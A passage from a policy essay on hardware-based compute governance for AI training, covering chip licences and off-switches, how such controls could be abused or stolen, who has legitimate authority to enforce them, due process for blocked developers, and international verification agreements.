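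Buyers could also switch to other chipmakers. Opponents of location checks argue that foreign buyers would turn to Huawei if American chips came with controls. Transformer noted in September 2025 that Huawei was still far behind in quality and scale. A sudden switch is therefore unlikely, but controls could still lead governments to invest more in alternatives. Ansari cites a model of export controls by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict rules speed up a rival's own chip development and lax ones allow persistent evasion.

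### How long will chipmaking stay concentrated?

Chip-level enforcement is practical only while a few companies make the advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to last for the coming years, because several stages of production are concentrated. A rival would have to replace ASML's lithography machines, TSMC's factories, the packaging services that join processors to memory, where TSMC also dominates, and high-bandwidth memory, which only three companies make.

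Ansari is less confident, and his sources disagree about China's progress. One describes China as generations behind in key chipmaking equipment, while another reports Chinese chips approaching the performance of recent Western designs. Even if Koopmanschap and Barten are right about the coming years, the concentration has to last beyond them, because controlled chips might not be common until 2032 to 2035. It will probably last long enough to introduce location checks and firmware licences, but nobody can be confident that it will last long enough for flexHEG and embedded off-switches, which need new hardware.

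If every new chip carried controls, rapid growth would shrink the share of computing power outside the scheme. New computing capacity doubles every nine months, according to Epoch AI, or grows about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, uncontrolled chips would fall to about a sixth of the world's computing power within two years. But they would still work, and a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents is enough for 200 simultaneous runs like the example, if their owners brought them together.

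### When partial coverage is enough

Supporters of compute governance can accept most of these gaps and still defend the scheme, because evasion takes time and money. Seferis and Fist assume that a developer wants to finish secret training within about 18 months. They don't claim their method would make it impossible, but they regard a delay to three years or more as "effectively safe" because the most capable models will be more advanced by then.

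That is a good argument if the danger comes from the first models to gain an ability. A new model unusually good at finding software flaws does most damage before others have used similar models to repair those flaws. Three years of delay would give defenders time to make the repairs. Partial coverage may also be enough to make large companies assess their models, because they have offices, contracts and staff within reach of the law. A rule that bound the five developers in the table would cover most of the runs likely to produce new abilities.

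The argument is weaker if a model with a particular ability remains dangerous no matter how advanced competing models are. If a model could help a small group build a biological weapon, and no good defence existed, a three-year delay would only postpone the danger. Falling compute requirements would bring such a model within reach of smaller sites.

A government with its own chips and data centres could train models even if every private provider refused to serve it, so only an agreement that lets inspectors in could bring its training runs under the rule. Developers in countries outside the scheme would also avoid any delay from its approval process. If approval adds three months to every covered run, the developers who comply lose three months of their lead over those outside the scheme each time.

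## How could the power to switch off compute be abused?

Closing the gaps in coverage would also make the block more useful to anyone who wanted to misuse it. A chip that checks for an operating licence can verify who signed the licence, but not why the authority refused to renew it. The chip would stop working whether its owner had trained a model without a safety assessment or published a newspaper that the government dislikes. Petrie and colleagues, who proposed flexHEG, acknowledge that a worldwide system for controlling compute would have significant potential for abuse.

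A government could use the block against political opponents or foreign states, and a provider could use it against commercial rivals. An intruder could steal the keys that sign licences. Officials could also gradually extend the block to purposes nobody agreed to. Nobody has shown that any AI chip in use contains such a block, so most of the evidence about abuse comes from companies that cut off ordinary internet and cloud services.

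### Governments against opponents and foreign states

In January 2011, during the protests against President Mubarak, the Egyptian government ordered internet and mobile companies to disconnect their customers, and most of the country was offline for about five days. Vodafone said that Egyptian law obliged it to comply. This abuse required only companies that could disconnect people and a law that let officials order them to do it.

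Sanctions can have a similar effect across borders. On 18 July 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner that is mostly Russian-owned and has about 8% of the country's refining capacity. Microsoft, an American company, then suspended its services to Nayara, whose employees lost access to their email and company data, according to Hydrocarbon Processing (2025). Nayara blamed Microsoft's "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions and said it had fully paid for the licences, S&P Global reported. It went to the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the services on 30 July, before the hearing. The court recorded that the immediate complaint was resolved and left Nayara free to return to court, Rediff (2025) reported.

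Nobody established whether the sanctions required Microsoft to act, so the Nayara case shows that the power exists but not that anyone abused it. A company that fears a penalty for doing too little may well do more than the law demands. The owner of an Indian data centre full of American chips would have the same worry about licences from the US government, which an Indian court could not issue.

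The case of Karim Khan, the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor, comes closer to abuse, but the facts are disputed. The United States imposed sanctions on Khan in February 2025, after the court had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that the company had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. Both accounts could be true, because Microsoft also said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the official's "disconnection", which leaves it unclear who removed the account. If Microsoft did, the US dispute with the court led the prosecutor's email provider to cut him off. People who regard the sanctions as punishment for doing his job will call that abuse,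 while the US government considers the sanctions lawful.

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, an AI chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips had mature technology for tracking and remote shutdown (TRT World, 2025). Nvidia replied that its chips had no "backdoors" that would let anyone access or control them remotely (Fortune, 2025).

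The regulator published no technical evidence, so the H20 dispute does not show that the power exists, let alone that anyone abused it. Beijing was also promoting its own chips, which gave it a commercial reason to cast doubt on American ones. But its suspicion of American intentions had some basis, as within a week a senior US official confirmed that Washington was discussing changes to chips that would make them easier to track, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025).

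Allies may have similar doubts. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, compares chip controls to the F-35 fighter jet, which Spain, Portugal and Switzerland reconsidered buying, partly over concerns about American control through its software. Ansari also thinks the main objection to remote disablement is political, because many states would not accept another country having that leverage over them.

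### Providers against rivals and customers

In 2021 the social network Parler sued Amazon, claiming that Amazon had stopped hosting it to protect Twitter, another customer, from a competitor. Parler was popular with many supporters of President Trump. On 9 January, three days after Trump supporters stormed the US Capitol, Amazon told Parler that it would stop hosting the service the next day. Amazon said it had reported 98 posts that encouraged violence and that Parler could not moderate its users effectively. Parler also claimed that the contract promised 30 days' notice. A federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service and found only faint speculation behind the claim of a conspiracy with Twitter. Parler returned about a month later with another host.

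The Parler case shows that a cloud company can take a large service offline with about a day's notice, but it is poor evidence of a provider attacking a rival. A better example involved access to models, not chips. In June 2025, Anthropic cut off most of the direct access to its Claude models that it had sold to Windsurf, a maker of coding software, after news outlets reported that OpenAI was buying Windsurf. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Companies are generally free to make that choice, but it would be abuse for a provider to cut off a rival under a safety law and call it enforcement.

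A provider that trains its own models would have a motive to use this power against rivals, and it would not have to invent a violation because most flags would be false. In the earlier example of 200 large jobs with one violation among them, about six flags in seven are wrong. The provider could clear its own flagged run in an hour and take five days to clear a rival's, which would cost the rival about $54 million. Each decision would look like ordinary caution. With only six or seven flags a year, an auditor could hardly prove bias from the numbers, so someone other than the provider should review any stop that affects a competitor.

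Microsoft used its discretion as a provider differently when it acted against a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. *The Guardian* published its report of mass surveillance on 6 August 2025, and Microsoft announced a review nine days later. After finding preliminary evidence that supported the report, Microsoft disabled particular subscriptions on 25 September, including some cloud storage and AI services (Crouse, 2025, *Microsoft Restricts Israel Defense Ministry’s Azure Access After Surveillance Report*). It left its cybersecurity services to Israel in place. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith told employees that Microsoft was a company, not a government, and decided what to offer like any other company.

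On these facts, Microsoft did not abuse its power, because it applied a published term to specific services after an investigation. But according to *Guardian* reporting reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the unit had apparently moved its data out of Microsoft's data centre before the cut-off, within days of the article, and sources said it planned to use Amazon instead. A provider that wants a cut-off to be effective therefore has a reason to give no warning, which also deprives an innocent customer of the chance to object.

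### Stolen keys

Thieves have stolen signing keys from large technology companies. In 2022 a group called Lapsus$ published two of Nvidia's code-signing certificates, and other criminals used them to make malicious software look like Nvidia's. In 2023 hackers whom Microsoft linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to read the email of senior American officials. A US government review board counted more than 500 victims and reported that Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and should have retired it in 2021.

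What a thief could do to AI chips depends on which key they steal. A thief with the key that signs operating licences could issue unlimited licences and run chips that the authority had refused to license. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes this kind of licence, lists forgery as a major risk. The thief could not use the key to stop anyone's chips, because an extra licence only keeps them running. An attacker who wanted to halt chips would have to destroy every copy of the key or cut the chips off from the authority until their current licences ran out.

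A stolen firmware key would be more dangerous. A thief who could also deliver an update might install firmware that ignored licences or would not run at all.

### Purposes nobody agreed to

A British internet filter shows how a system built to block one thing can be used to block another. In 2004 BT, a large internet provider, introduced a system called Cleanfeed to block images of child sexual abuse. In 2011 film studios asked the High Court to make BT use it against a website that helped people find pirated films. The judge agreed, partly because BT already had the technology and could use it at modest cost. He acted openly under copyright law, so this was not an abuse of power. But the public had accepted a filter against child abuse, and the studios would have had a harder case if BT had needed to build one for copyright.

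The Chip Security Act raises the same concern. According to CSIS, the 2025 draft would first require location checks within 180 days. The government would then study further mechanisms, including ways to throttle a chip, and could require them within two years. Supporters reply that the bill rules out a kill switch. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause that bars reading the bill "as requiring" a mechanism that hinders a chip's functioning.

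That clause would stop the Commerce Department from claiming that the Act required a kill switch. Congress could still require one in a second law, such as the licensing bill that Foster plans, but it would have to vote on that law in public. Private companies can extend a tool's purpose without such a vote. Nvidia first presented Fleet Intelligence as a way for customers to monitor their chips' performance, and now requires some overseas cloud companies to use it to help combat smuggling.

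### Splitting the key among five holders

One way to guard against abuse and theft is to give several parties their own keys. The chip then accepts a decision only if enough of the parties have signed it. Petrie and Aarne describe a check that counts valid signatures from different signers and could require more signatures for some kinds of decisions than for others.

Suppose there are five holders and a decision needs four signatures. The effect depends on what the signatures are for.

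- **Signatures to keep chips running.** Any two holders can halt everything. If two refuse, only three can sign, no licence is valid, and the chips stop when their allowance runs out.
- **Signatures to stop chips.** Any two holders can prevent a stop. If two refuse, only three can sign, and the chips carry on.

In the first arrangement, two governments could refuse to sign licences until the other three met their demands. Because each licence names a chip, they could even target one country by signing for every country except that one. In the second, switching off an opponent would take four holders acting together, but two governments could block the shutdown of a dangerous training run by their own companies.

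The second arrangement is harder to abuse but much easier to evade, because a chip's owner can block an order to stop. The order works if it reaches a cloud provider's scheduler, but a company with its own data centre can ignore it.

If chips need *k* signatures from *n* holders to keep running, *n* − *k* + 1 refusals halt them. The last column of the table assumes that licences last a day and that each holder independently fails to sign on 5% of days, through illness or a broken connection.

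| Signatures needed to run, out of five | Refusals that halt the chips | Days a year when absences alone halt them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | almost none |
| 2 | 4 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 1 | 83 |

The first two columns always add up to six, so making it harder to run chips without permission makes it easier to shut them all down. In the example, a thief would need four keys to forge a licence, but an attacker could halt every chip by disabling any two key holders.

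*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers having chips accept a licence from any one of several major states. An owner would lose the use of its chips only if all of those states refused. But any one of them could also license its own dangerous run, so the most permissive state would in effect set its own rule.

The same paper proposes a better way to change the rules on flexHEG processors. Each set of rules expires after perhaps three months. Every holder must sign a new set, but a majority can extend the old one. With five holders, any one could veto a new restriction, but the chips would lock only if three refused an extension. Allowing a majority to extend the rules matters most if one state has secretly found a way around the lock on its own chips. If every extension needed that state's signature, it could disable everyone else's chips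 by refusing to sign.

A majority could still cheat. Three holders might publicly agree to stricter rules and then secretly extend the old ones for their own data centres. Chips could attest which version they were running, but a government could hide some by claiming they had gone missing in transit. The paper suggests storing each holder's key in a device that numbers everything it signs and won't sign two conflicting versions, though it leaves the details to further research.

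For ordinary licences, requiring three of five signatures seems most sensible, because no two holders could force a shutdown and a thief would still need three keys. The holders must also be independent. Five agencies that answer to one president amount to a single holder, and five companies in one country may all have to obey the same secret order. Ansari found no prototype of shared control over training runs, and lists open questions about who should sign and what happens when a signatory does not respond.

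### Inspection, permitted grounds, logs and expiry

Open firmware would have helped in the H20 dispute, because the Chinese regulator could have looked for a shutdown command in the code instead of trusting a denial. Petrie and colleagues want the whole flexHEG design to be open for this reason. They would also keep the circuit that destroys secrets after tampering separate from the main processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely. But publishing the code and design would not prove that a particular chip runs that code or that its circuits match that design. Inspectors would have to take a sample of chips apart to check. Openness also would not prevent authorised people from misusing a known function.

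A fixed list of permitted grounds partly addresses that problem. The law might allow refusal only when a run above 10^26 FLOP lacks approval, and prohibit refusal based on the customer's politics or nationality. But a chip cannot verify the reason for a refusal, and a dishonest official can always cite a permitted one. Petrie and colleagues therefore distinguish rules that apply to every chip from licences that an authority can deny to one owner. General rules make it harder to single someone out, but holders with enough votes could still restrict a type of model that mainly one country uses.

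Designers can also limit abuse by withholding the information an abuser would need. If a chip proves that it is near an approved server without identifying itself, the server's owner can decide which locations are acceptable but cannot single out one customer's chips.

Petrie and colleagues suggest a minimum of permitted computing that no authority could take away, which they compare to a bill of rights. Small clusters could always run anything, and large ones could always run models that the authorities had irrevocably approved. A hospital could then keep using an approved model during a political dispute. But nobody could reliably correct a mistake in the guaranteed minimum, or withdraw an approved model that later proved dangerous.

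Public logs could expose a pattern of unfair decisions. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes recording every licence and every enforcement action in a log that outsiders can audit. Each entry could include a hash of the one before it, so that changing an old entry would break the chain. But the main form of abuse in a licensing scheme is withholding a licence, which leaves no entry. Proving that nobody signed a licence would probably take evidence from every device that holds the signing key, according to Petrie and Aarne. The log should therefore include requests too, so that outsiders can see which ones received no answer. Some details would have to stay confidential, because a request shows how many chips a developer is using.

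A chip stops when its licence expires, which favours the authority that issues licences. To protect owners, a legislature could also make the authority's legal power to refuse licences expire after, say, two years unless a new vote renewed it. Experience with such clauses is mixed. The US Congress made several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 temporary, then repeatedly extended the one that the government had used to collect telephone records in bulk, and let it lapse only in 2020. Chips should keep running after the power to refuse licences ends, so they would need a way to recognise that it had ended. Otherwise they would stop for lack of a licence that nobody had the authority to sign.

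### Is any remote block a new target?

Nvidia objects to remote blocks even if a trustworthy government controls them. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, it argues that hackers and hostile states could exploit a built-in off-switch, because a single flaw could let them disable machines everywhere. It mentions hospital scanners and air-traffic radar among the systems that use its chips. Security engineers normally add layers of protection so that no single failure is fatal, and Nvidia argues that a kill switch would instead create a single point of failure.

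Nvidia's historical example is the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government introduced in 1993 with a way for officials to decrypt messages. Researchers soon found serious flaws in it, and the government abandoned the project after a public backlash. Supporters of chip controls answer that Clipper used a secret algorithm and gave access to private communications, whereas a location check does neither. An operating licence need not expose data either, so the comparison is weaker on privacy than on trust, where it is relevant because foreign customers avoided Clipper whether or not anyone had misused it. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in the argument, since it would lose sales if customers distrusted its chips.

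Petrie's design for embedded off-switches must prevent an attacker from using them to block lawful work, steal data or alter calculations. Several parties would have to cooperate to sign a licence, using hardened devices that never release their keys. Backups in different places would protect against someone destroying the keys.

He also suggests a different key for each batch of chips. If 100,000 H100s came in ten equal batches, a thief with one batch's key could unlock 10,000 of them, which would need about 290 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. That protection disappears if the holders store all ten keys in the same place.

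These measures answer much of the objection about theft. Nvidia's chips already depend on a firmware signing key, so attackers already have a valuable target. But an operator can currently postpone a firmware update and keep working. With a licence check, the operator would need a new licence from outside every few days, and an attacker who interrupted the supply of licences for long enough would stop every chip that relied on it. Longer licences reduce this risk but also delay enforcement.

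## Who has the right to enforce, and what would make it legitimate?

Shared keys and public logs make a block harder to misuse, but they don't determine who should hold the keys. A provider could block only training runs that had broken the 10^26 rule and still have no right to block them. That right could come from a contract with the customer, an agreement among companies, a statute or an international agreement. The source of the right also largely determines where a wrongly blocked developer can take its complaint.

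### Four sources of authority

| Source | Who writes the rule | Who applies it | Who can overturn a block | Who answers for a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terms of service | The provider | The provider | The provider, or a court applying the contract | Mostly the customer |
| Industry accord | The companies that sign | Each company | Each company, or a court if the accord breaks competition law | Nobody in particular |
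| Statute | A legislature, with an agency setting the figures | Providers, under the agency's supervision | The agency, then the courts | The provider or the state, as the statute decides |
| International agreement | Governments | An international body, national agencies or the chips | The governments that control the body | Usually nobody a developer can sue |

Providers can already enforce their terms of service, which customers have agreed to, but that agreement means little when five companies own 71% of the world's AI computing power. Cloud contracts also commonly limit a provider's liability for mistakes to roughly what the customer has paid. Microsoft's president described it as a company, not a government, when it cut off the Israeli unit. Being a company is a good reason for Microsoft to choose its own customers, but it gives little justification for letting Microsoft decide which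 AI models anyone may train.

An accord among providers would cover more of the market without a new law. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, pledged not to develop or deploy a model of their own if they could not keep its risks within limits they had set. They did not promise to refuse anyone else's models. An agreement among competitors to refuse a customer may be an illegal boycott under antitrust law. An accord can also hide who made a decision. Since 2017, several internet companies have shared a database of hashes of terrorist images and videos, and each decides what to do when it finds a match. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek called such arrangements "content cartels" in a 2020 essay, because outsiders can't easily check what the companies have listed or why. A developer on a shared list of violators might lose five providers in a day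 without learning which of them had listed it.

Under a statute, elected legislators choose the rule and courts can review how companies apply it, but legislators still have to decide who pays for mistakes. In 2006 the bank HSBC held up payments by a customer, Jayesh Shah, because its staff suspected money laundering. Shah sued, saying the delays had cost him more than $300 million. The Court of Appeal in London ruled in 2010 that the bank had to prove its staff had actually had that suspicion. Two years later the High Court found that they had, so Shah received nothing, although nobody had shown that he had laundered money. A compute statute that protected providers in the same way would leave a lawful developer to bear the cost of any stoppage the provider ordered in good faith.

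International bodies are even harder to hold accountable, because they usually have immunity in national courts. In 2016 an American appeals court dismissed a claim against the United Nations by Haitian victims of a cholera epidemic that its peacekeepers had brought to the country. An AI company would presumably face the same obstacle if an international authority wrongly switched off its chips.

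### Providers as regulatory intermediaries

Most accounts of regulation have two parties, a regulator and a target. "Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries" (Kenneth Abbott, David Levi-Faur and Duncan Snidal, 2017) adds a third, an intermediary that the regulator enlists because it has something the regulator lacks, such as the capacity to act, expertise, independence or legitimacy.

Under the 10^26 rule, the agency is the regulator, the developer is the target and the compute provider is the intermediary. The provider can act because it controls the chips. It knows how the chips work, but may know little about whether a model is dangerous. Its independence is doubtful, because the developer is its customer and perhaps its competitor. It has no public mandate, so any legitimacy has to come from the law that enlists it. These are good reasons to leave the safety judgement to the agency and have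 the provider only check the signature.

A third party also creates more ways for the scheme to go wrong. Economists have long worried that an industry will capture its regulator, so that the regulator serves the companies it oversees. Abbott and his co-authors point out that a target can also capture the intermediary, and an intermediary can capture the regulator. Credit rating agencies are a well-known case. American banking rules relied on their ratings, but the companies issuing the securities paid for the ratings, and the agencies gave top ratings to mortgage securities that collapsed in 2007 and 2008. Congress later told regulators to stop relying on ratings in their rules.

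A provider that earns $313 million from a 29-day run has a similar reason to overlook a missing approval. The agency may also come to depend on the provider, because only the provider sees what the machines are doing. Fines for missed violations would give the provider a reason to look for them, but if it pays nothing for wrongful stops, it will stop too many runs. A statute therefore has to penalise both errors and give the agency its own access to the records.

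Providers also differ in how much they can see and control. *From Compute to Coercion*, a legal paper on AI-enabled influence and cyber operations, proposes basing each provider's duties on how severe and likely the harm is, what the provider knows, and how much control it has over the infrastructure. Under that approach, a company that schedules its customers' jobs would have greater duties than one that rents out bare servers.

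### Can the Commerce Department regulate rented computing?

The remote-access rule for rented chips is a current example of a rule whose enforcer's authority is in doubt. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the government control exports and foreign transfers of commodities, software and technology. Renting out computing power looks more like a service because the provider ships nothing to the user, and BIS used to advise that it was one.

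BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its powers to chips that foreign companies use through the cloud. WilmerHale infers from this that BIS thought it needed the law. Congress has not passed the bill, and BIS issued its rule anyway. BIS's announcement described the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement within the government.

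BIS appears to have a good claim to authority over future chip sales but a weak one over rentals of chips already abroad. Sending a chip to Malaysia is plainly an export, and BIS has long attached conditions about who will use the exports it approves. For chips already in Malaysia, it relies on treating rental to a new customer as a transfer within the country. Its regulations arguably allow this, but the chip doesn't move, its owner stays the same, and the renter never holds it. WilmerHale adds that the rule does not identify which existing prohibition a licence would lift for data centres that already serve restricted companies.

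A court could settle the question, but may not do so soon. Since 2024, federal judges have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law, which would help a challenger. But the 2018 Act exempts BIS from most of the ordinary rules for judicial review. A challenger would probably have to show that BIS had clearly exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Few operators will want to sue while they depend on BIS for their next shipment of chips, so a rule of doubtful legality can bind companies for years.

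If a government added a safety condition to the export rules, that condition would be subject to the same dispute. It also would not apply to an American company training a model in Texas, because nothing leaves the country. A statute meant to stop unsafe training should name the activity it regulates, the agency in charge and the court that hears challenges.

### What a blocked developer is owed

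Even an enforcer with clear authority may not act however it likes. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued that rules must be public, clear, possible to obey and known in advance, and that officials must apply them as written. Courts usually add that measures should be proportionate and that the people affected should receive notice, reasons and a prompt, independent hearing.

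The agency should publish the code that applies the 10^26 rule, including its assumptions about chip speed, because software may apply a different rule from the one in the statute. Danielle Citron's "Technological Due Process" (2008) describes a Colorado benefits system in which programmers had encoded more than 900 incorrect rules. The agency should keep the workings of any detector confidential, since evaders would study them, but let the reviewing court examine them.

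The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 is a useful model for notice and reasons. When a company that hosts users' material removes something or suspends an account, it must tell the user by the time the restriction takes effect. The statement has to give:

- what the restriction is, and how long it lasts
- the facts behind it
- whether software detected the problem or made the decision
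- the law or contract term the company relied on, and why it applies
- how to challenge the decision

The duty covers companies that store data in the cloud, but it concerns the material a user provides, so it probably would not apply to a halted training job. A compute statute could easily copy the duty. The lawful developer whose poor software held its 100,000 H100s to 25% of their peak speed would learn very little from a notice that read only "threshold exceeded". If the notice showed that the provider had multiplied 100,000 chips by 35 days and by 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the developer would see the wrong figure at once and could send its logs.

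The Act's appeals process is too slow for disputes over compute. Online platforms must accept complaints for at least six months after a decision, and qualified staff must supervise the responses. Users can then go to an independent dispute body, which normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in a very complex case. Its decision does not bind the platform. At the earlier figure of $10.8 million a day for 100,000 H100s, a 90-day wait would cost the developer $972 million, about three times the rent for the entire run. Urgent court hearings are quicker, but the delay is still expensive. The federal judge who refused Parler's request took ten days, and a wait that long would cost the developer $108 million.

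| Step | Digital Services Act | A paused training run |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | When the restriction takes effect | The same, with the full calculation |
| First human decision | "Timely" | Within a day |
| Independent decision | 90 to 180 days | Within three days |
| Effect | Not binding | Binding, with an appeal to a court |
| If the deadline passes | No automatic effect | The run resumes if the dispute is about the facts |

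The last row needs a limit. If the provider and the developer disagree about how large the run is, the run should resume when the reviewer misses the deadline, since each extra day adds only 3.5% of the threshold. If both accept that the run is above 10^26 FLOP and has no approval, a missed deadline should not count as approval. Otherwise developers could get around the safety assessment by overloading the reviewers.

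Three days is enough only if a panel already exists, with judges and engineers on call. With six or seven flags a year among 200 large jobs, such a panel would be affordable. It should be independent of both the provider and the agency that wrote the rule. It would also judge whether a pause is proportionate, and could replace it with a milder step, such as a limit on new chips.

The statute should also compensate developers whose runs are wrongly paused. At the false-positive rate used earlier, paying for every wrongful five-day pause would add about 0.5% to the cost of renting the clusters. A levy on large training runs could cover this. Regulators could borrow the Digital Services Act's requirement to publish estimates of automated tools' error rates.

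In the United States, the constitutional right to due process protects people from the government, not from companies. A provider that enforces its own terms owes the customer only what the contract promises. Courts may decide that due process applies if a statute requires the provider to block a customer's use, but developers should not have to win that argument first, so the statute should specify the procedure providers must follow.

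### Rules that nobody can break

A driver can break the speed limit and accept the penalty, but the owner of a locked chip has no such choice. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig described in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999) how software can regulate people much as law does, often without their noticing. Jonathan Zittrain's *The Future of the Internet* (2008) examined devices whose makers keep control of them after the sale. In 2006 a Texas jury found that EchoStar's video recorders infringed a TiVo patent, and the judge later ordered EchoStar to disable recording on most of the machines already in customers' homes. An appeals court suspended the order. The customers had broken no law and were not parties to the case, but the order would have removed a function they had paid for.

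Perfect enforcement also removes some of the ways people correct a legal system's mistakes. People sometimes break a law so that a court will rule on it, and prosecutors drop cases that make no sense. Emergencies can justify a violation, as when a driver speeds to a hospital. Mireille Hildebrandt argues in *Smart Technologies and the End(s) of Law* (2015) that law differs from technical control because people can disobey it and contest it in court.

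Some of this matters less for AI companies than for individuals. A company has no conscience to exercise, and it can challenge the 10^26 rule in court without first training a forbidden model, provided the statute allows it. The concern about outdated rules is more serious. A scheduler would keep applying the threshold even after it no longer corresponded to any danger, a change that a prosecutor might notice. Enforcement would also be perfect only for companies that use controlled chips, so smugglers could still disobey.

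The main reply is that punishment comes too late for some harms. Steven Shavell explained in "Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety" (1984) why lawsuits are a poor deterrent when the damage could exceed the responsible party's assets, or when victims might never sue. Both would be true of an engineered pandemic. Roger Brownsword, who is wary of replacing law with technical control, accepts in *Law, Technology and Society* (2019) that such control may be justified to protect the basic conditions every society depends on.

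A mistaken block is also usually easier to undo than a catastrophe, because the developer can train the model later. That isn't always true, since people could die if a medical model is delayed. Anyone who wants more control can call a harm catastrophic, so a legislature that accepts this reasoning should name the specific harms and limit the block to the few training runs that could cause them. It could also let an on-call judge lift the block within hours in an emergency, so that exceptions remain possible but someone has to answer for them publicly.

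### An agreement between rivals

A statute works because a government can compel both the provider and the developer to obey it. Rival states have no common government, so any rule between them depends on what each can verify and how it would respond to a violation.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers AI much smarter than humans a threat to human survival. Their treaty would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the limit in the 10^26 rule, and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility.

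The treaty would be governed by an Executive Council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China, and a technical body would do the daily work. The treaty requires operators to switch off chips that inspectors can't account for. It also allows for remote controls that would let the Council disable chips itself.

The Council would act only by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions. The United States or China could therefore block an inspection of its own sites, a finding that it had broken the treaty, or an order to disable its own chips. No other country would have this protection. Against these two countries, the largest AI powers, the treaty would rely on "Protective Actions", which a country could take on its own as a last resort. These include sabotage by hacking and military strikes on data centres. Other members would agree not to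 retaliate, and the Council would review the action afterwards, but again by consensus.

The treaty's deadlines are short by diplomatic standards but long compared with a forbidden run. A country accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs about seven hours to perform 10^24 operations, so it could complete five forbidden runs before the acknowledgement was due. Inspectors at the site would have to catch a run as it started. Scher and colleagues plan for constant access, but they accept that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty.

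### Automatic blocking or a political response?

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) compares two kinds of agreement that flexHEG processors could support. In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips block forbidden work, and no country can change the rules alone. In a verification-based agreement, the chips only produce proof of the work they have done. A country that breaks the rules, or stops proving that it obeys them, must expect the others to respond, probably by abandoning the limits too.

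Automatic rules commit a government in advance. A new president could not drop them overnight, because withdrawing would mean building new chips without the controls, and that would give other countries time to react. If the controls were trustworthy, inspectors would also have less need to track every chip. But someone would have to write a program that recognises dangerous computing from technical facts alone, and Aarne and Petrie doubt that this is fully possible. Whether a model is misused often depends on what people do with its output.

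They nevertheless expect verification to be more stable in most cases. A simplified version of their model shows why. Suppose each of two rivals values the present balance of power at 1, winning a race to advanced AI at 1.5, and losing or suffering a catastrophe at 0. The race ends in catastrophe with probability *c*. If it doesn't, whoever cheats first wins with probability *p*.

- Value of keeping the agreement: 1
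- Value of cheating: (1 − *c*) × *p* × 1.5

If *p* is 75%, cheating isn't worthwhile once *c* is above about 11%. Aarne and Petrie's fuller version gives a threshold of about 10%.

The type of agreement changes *p*. Suppose chips enforce the rules and one country has secretly learned to unlock its own. Its rival's chips stay locked for months after the rival discovers this, so *p* might be 90%, and cheating is worthwhile unless the chance of catastrophe exceeds 26%. Under verification, the rival can start racing the day it discovers the cheating. If that lowers *p* to 60%, cheating has a value of at most 0.9 and is never worthwhile. These values of *p* are only illustrations, but the direction of the change is convincing. Automatic blocking would be safer if a violation gave the cheater a decisive advantage within hours, because political leaders could not respond in time. Aarne and Petrie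 did not find such a violation plausible in 2025.

Verification has to be reliable for any of this to work. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper based partly on 18 interviews with experts, propose six largely independent layers:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that record traffic between chips
- sensors that measure power and other physical signs
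- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

If each of the six layers independently had an even chance of exposing a violation, together they would miss one in 64. The three that rely on people would miss one in eight by themselves, but they could start with little preparation, while the others need research. The chip layer is the furthest from being trustworthy, and correcting a flaw in it could mean replacing the chips. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

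They are cautious about any verification tool that can also switch off chips, because an adversary could use it as a weapon. In one of their alternatives, a country would use a small, known set of its own chips to issue operating licences to its data centres, and a rival would monitor all communication with those chips. The rival would learn of every licence but couldn't block any. It could still try to sabotage the licensing chips, so the country would keep spares in secure places.

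Nuclear diplomacy shows that a political response can fail even when inspectors detect a violation. The International Atomic Energy Agency reported North Korea to the UN Security Council in 1993 for breaking its obligations. After thirteen years of negotiations, sanctions and broken agreements, the country carried out its first nuclear test.

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran tried to make the response more automatic. If a participant complained of a serious violation, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so no permanent member could protect Iran with a veto. An operating licence works the same way, because work stops unless someone renews permission. Britain, France and Germany triggered this process in August 2025, and the UN announced the sanctions' return a month later. Russia and China called the return invalid and refused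 to recognise it. Governments still had to carry out the sanctions, even though their legal return was automatic.

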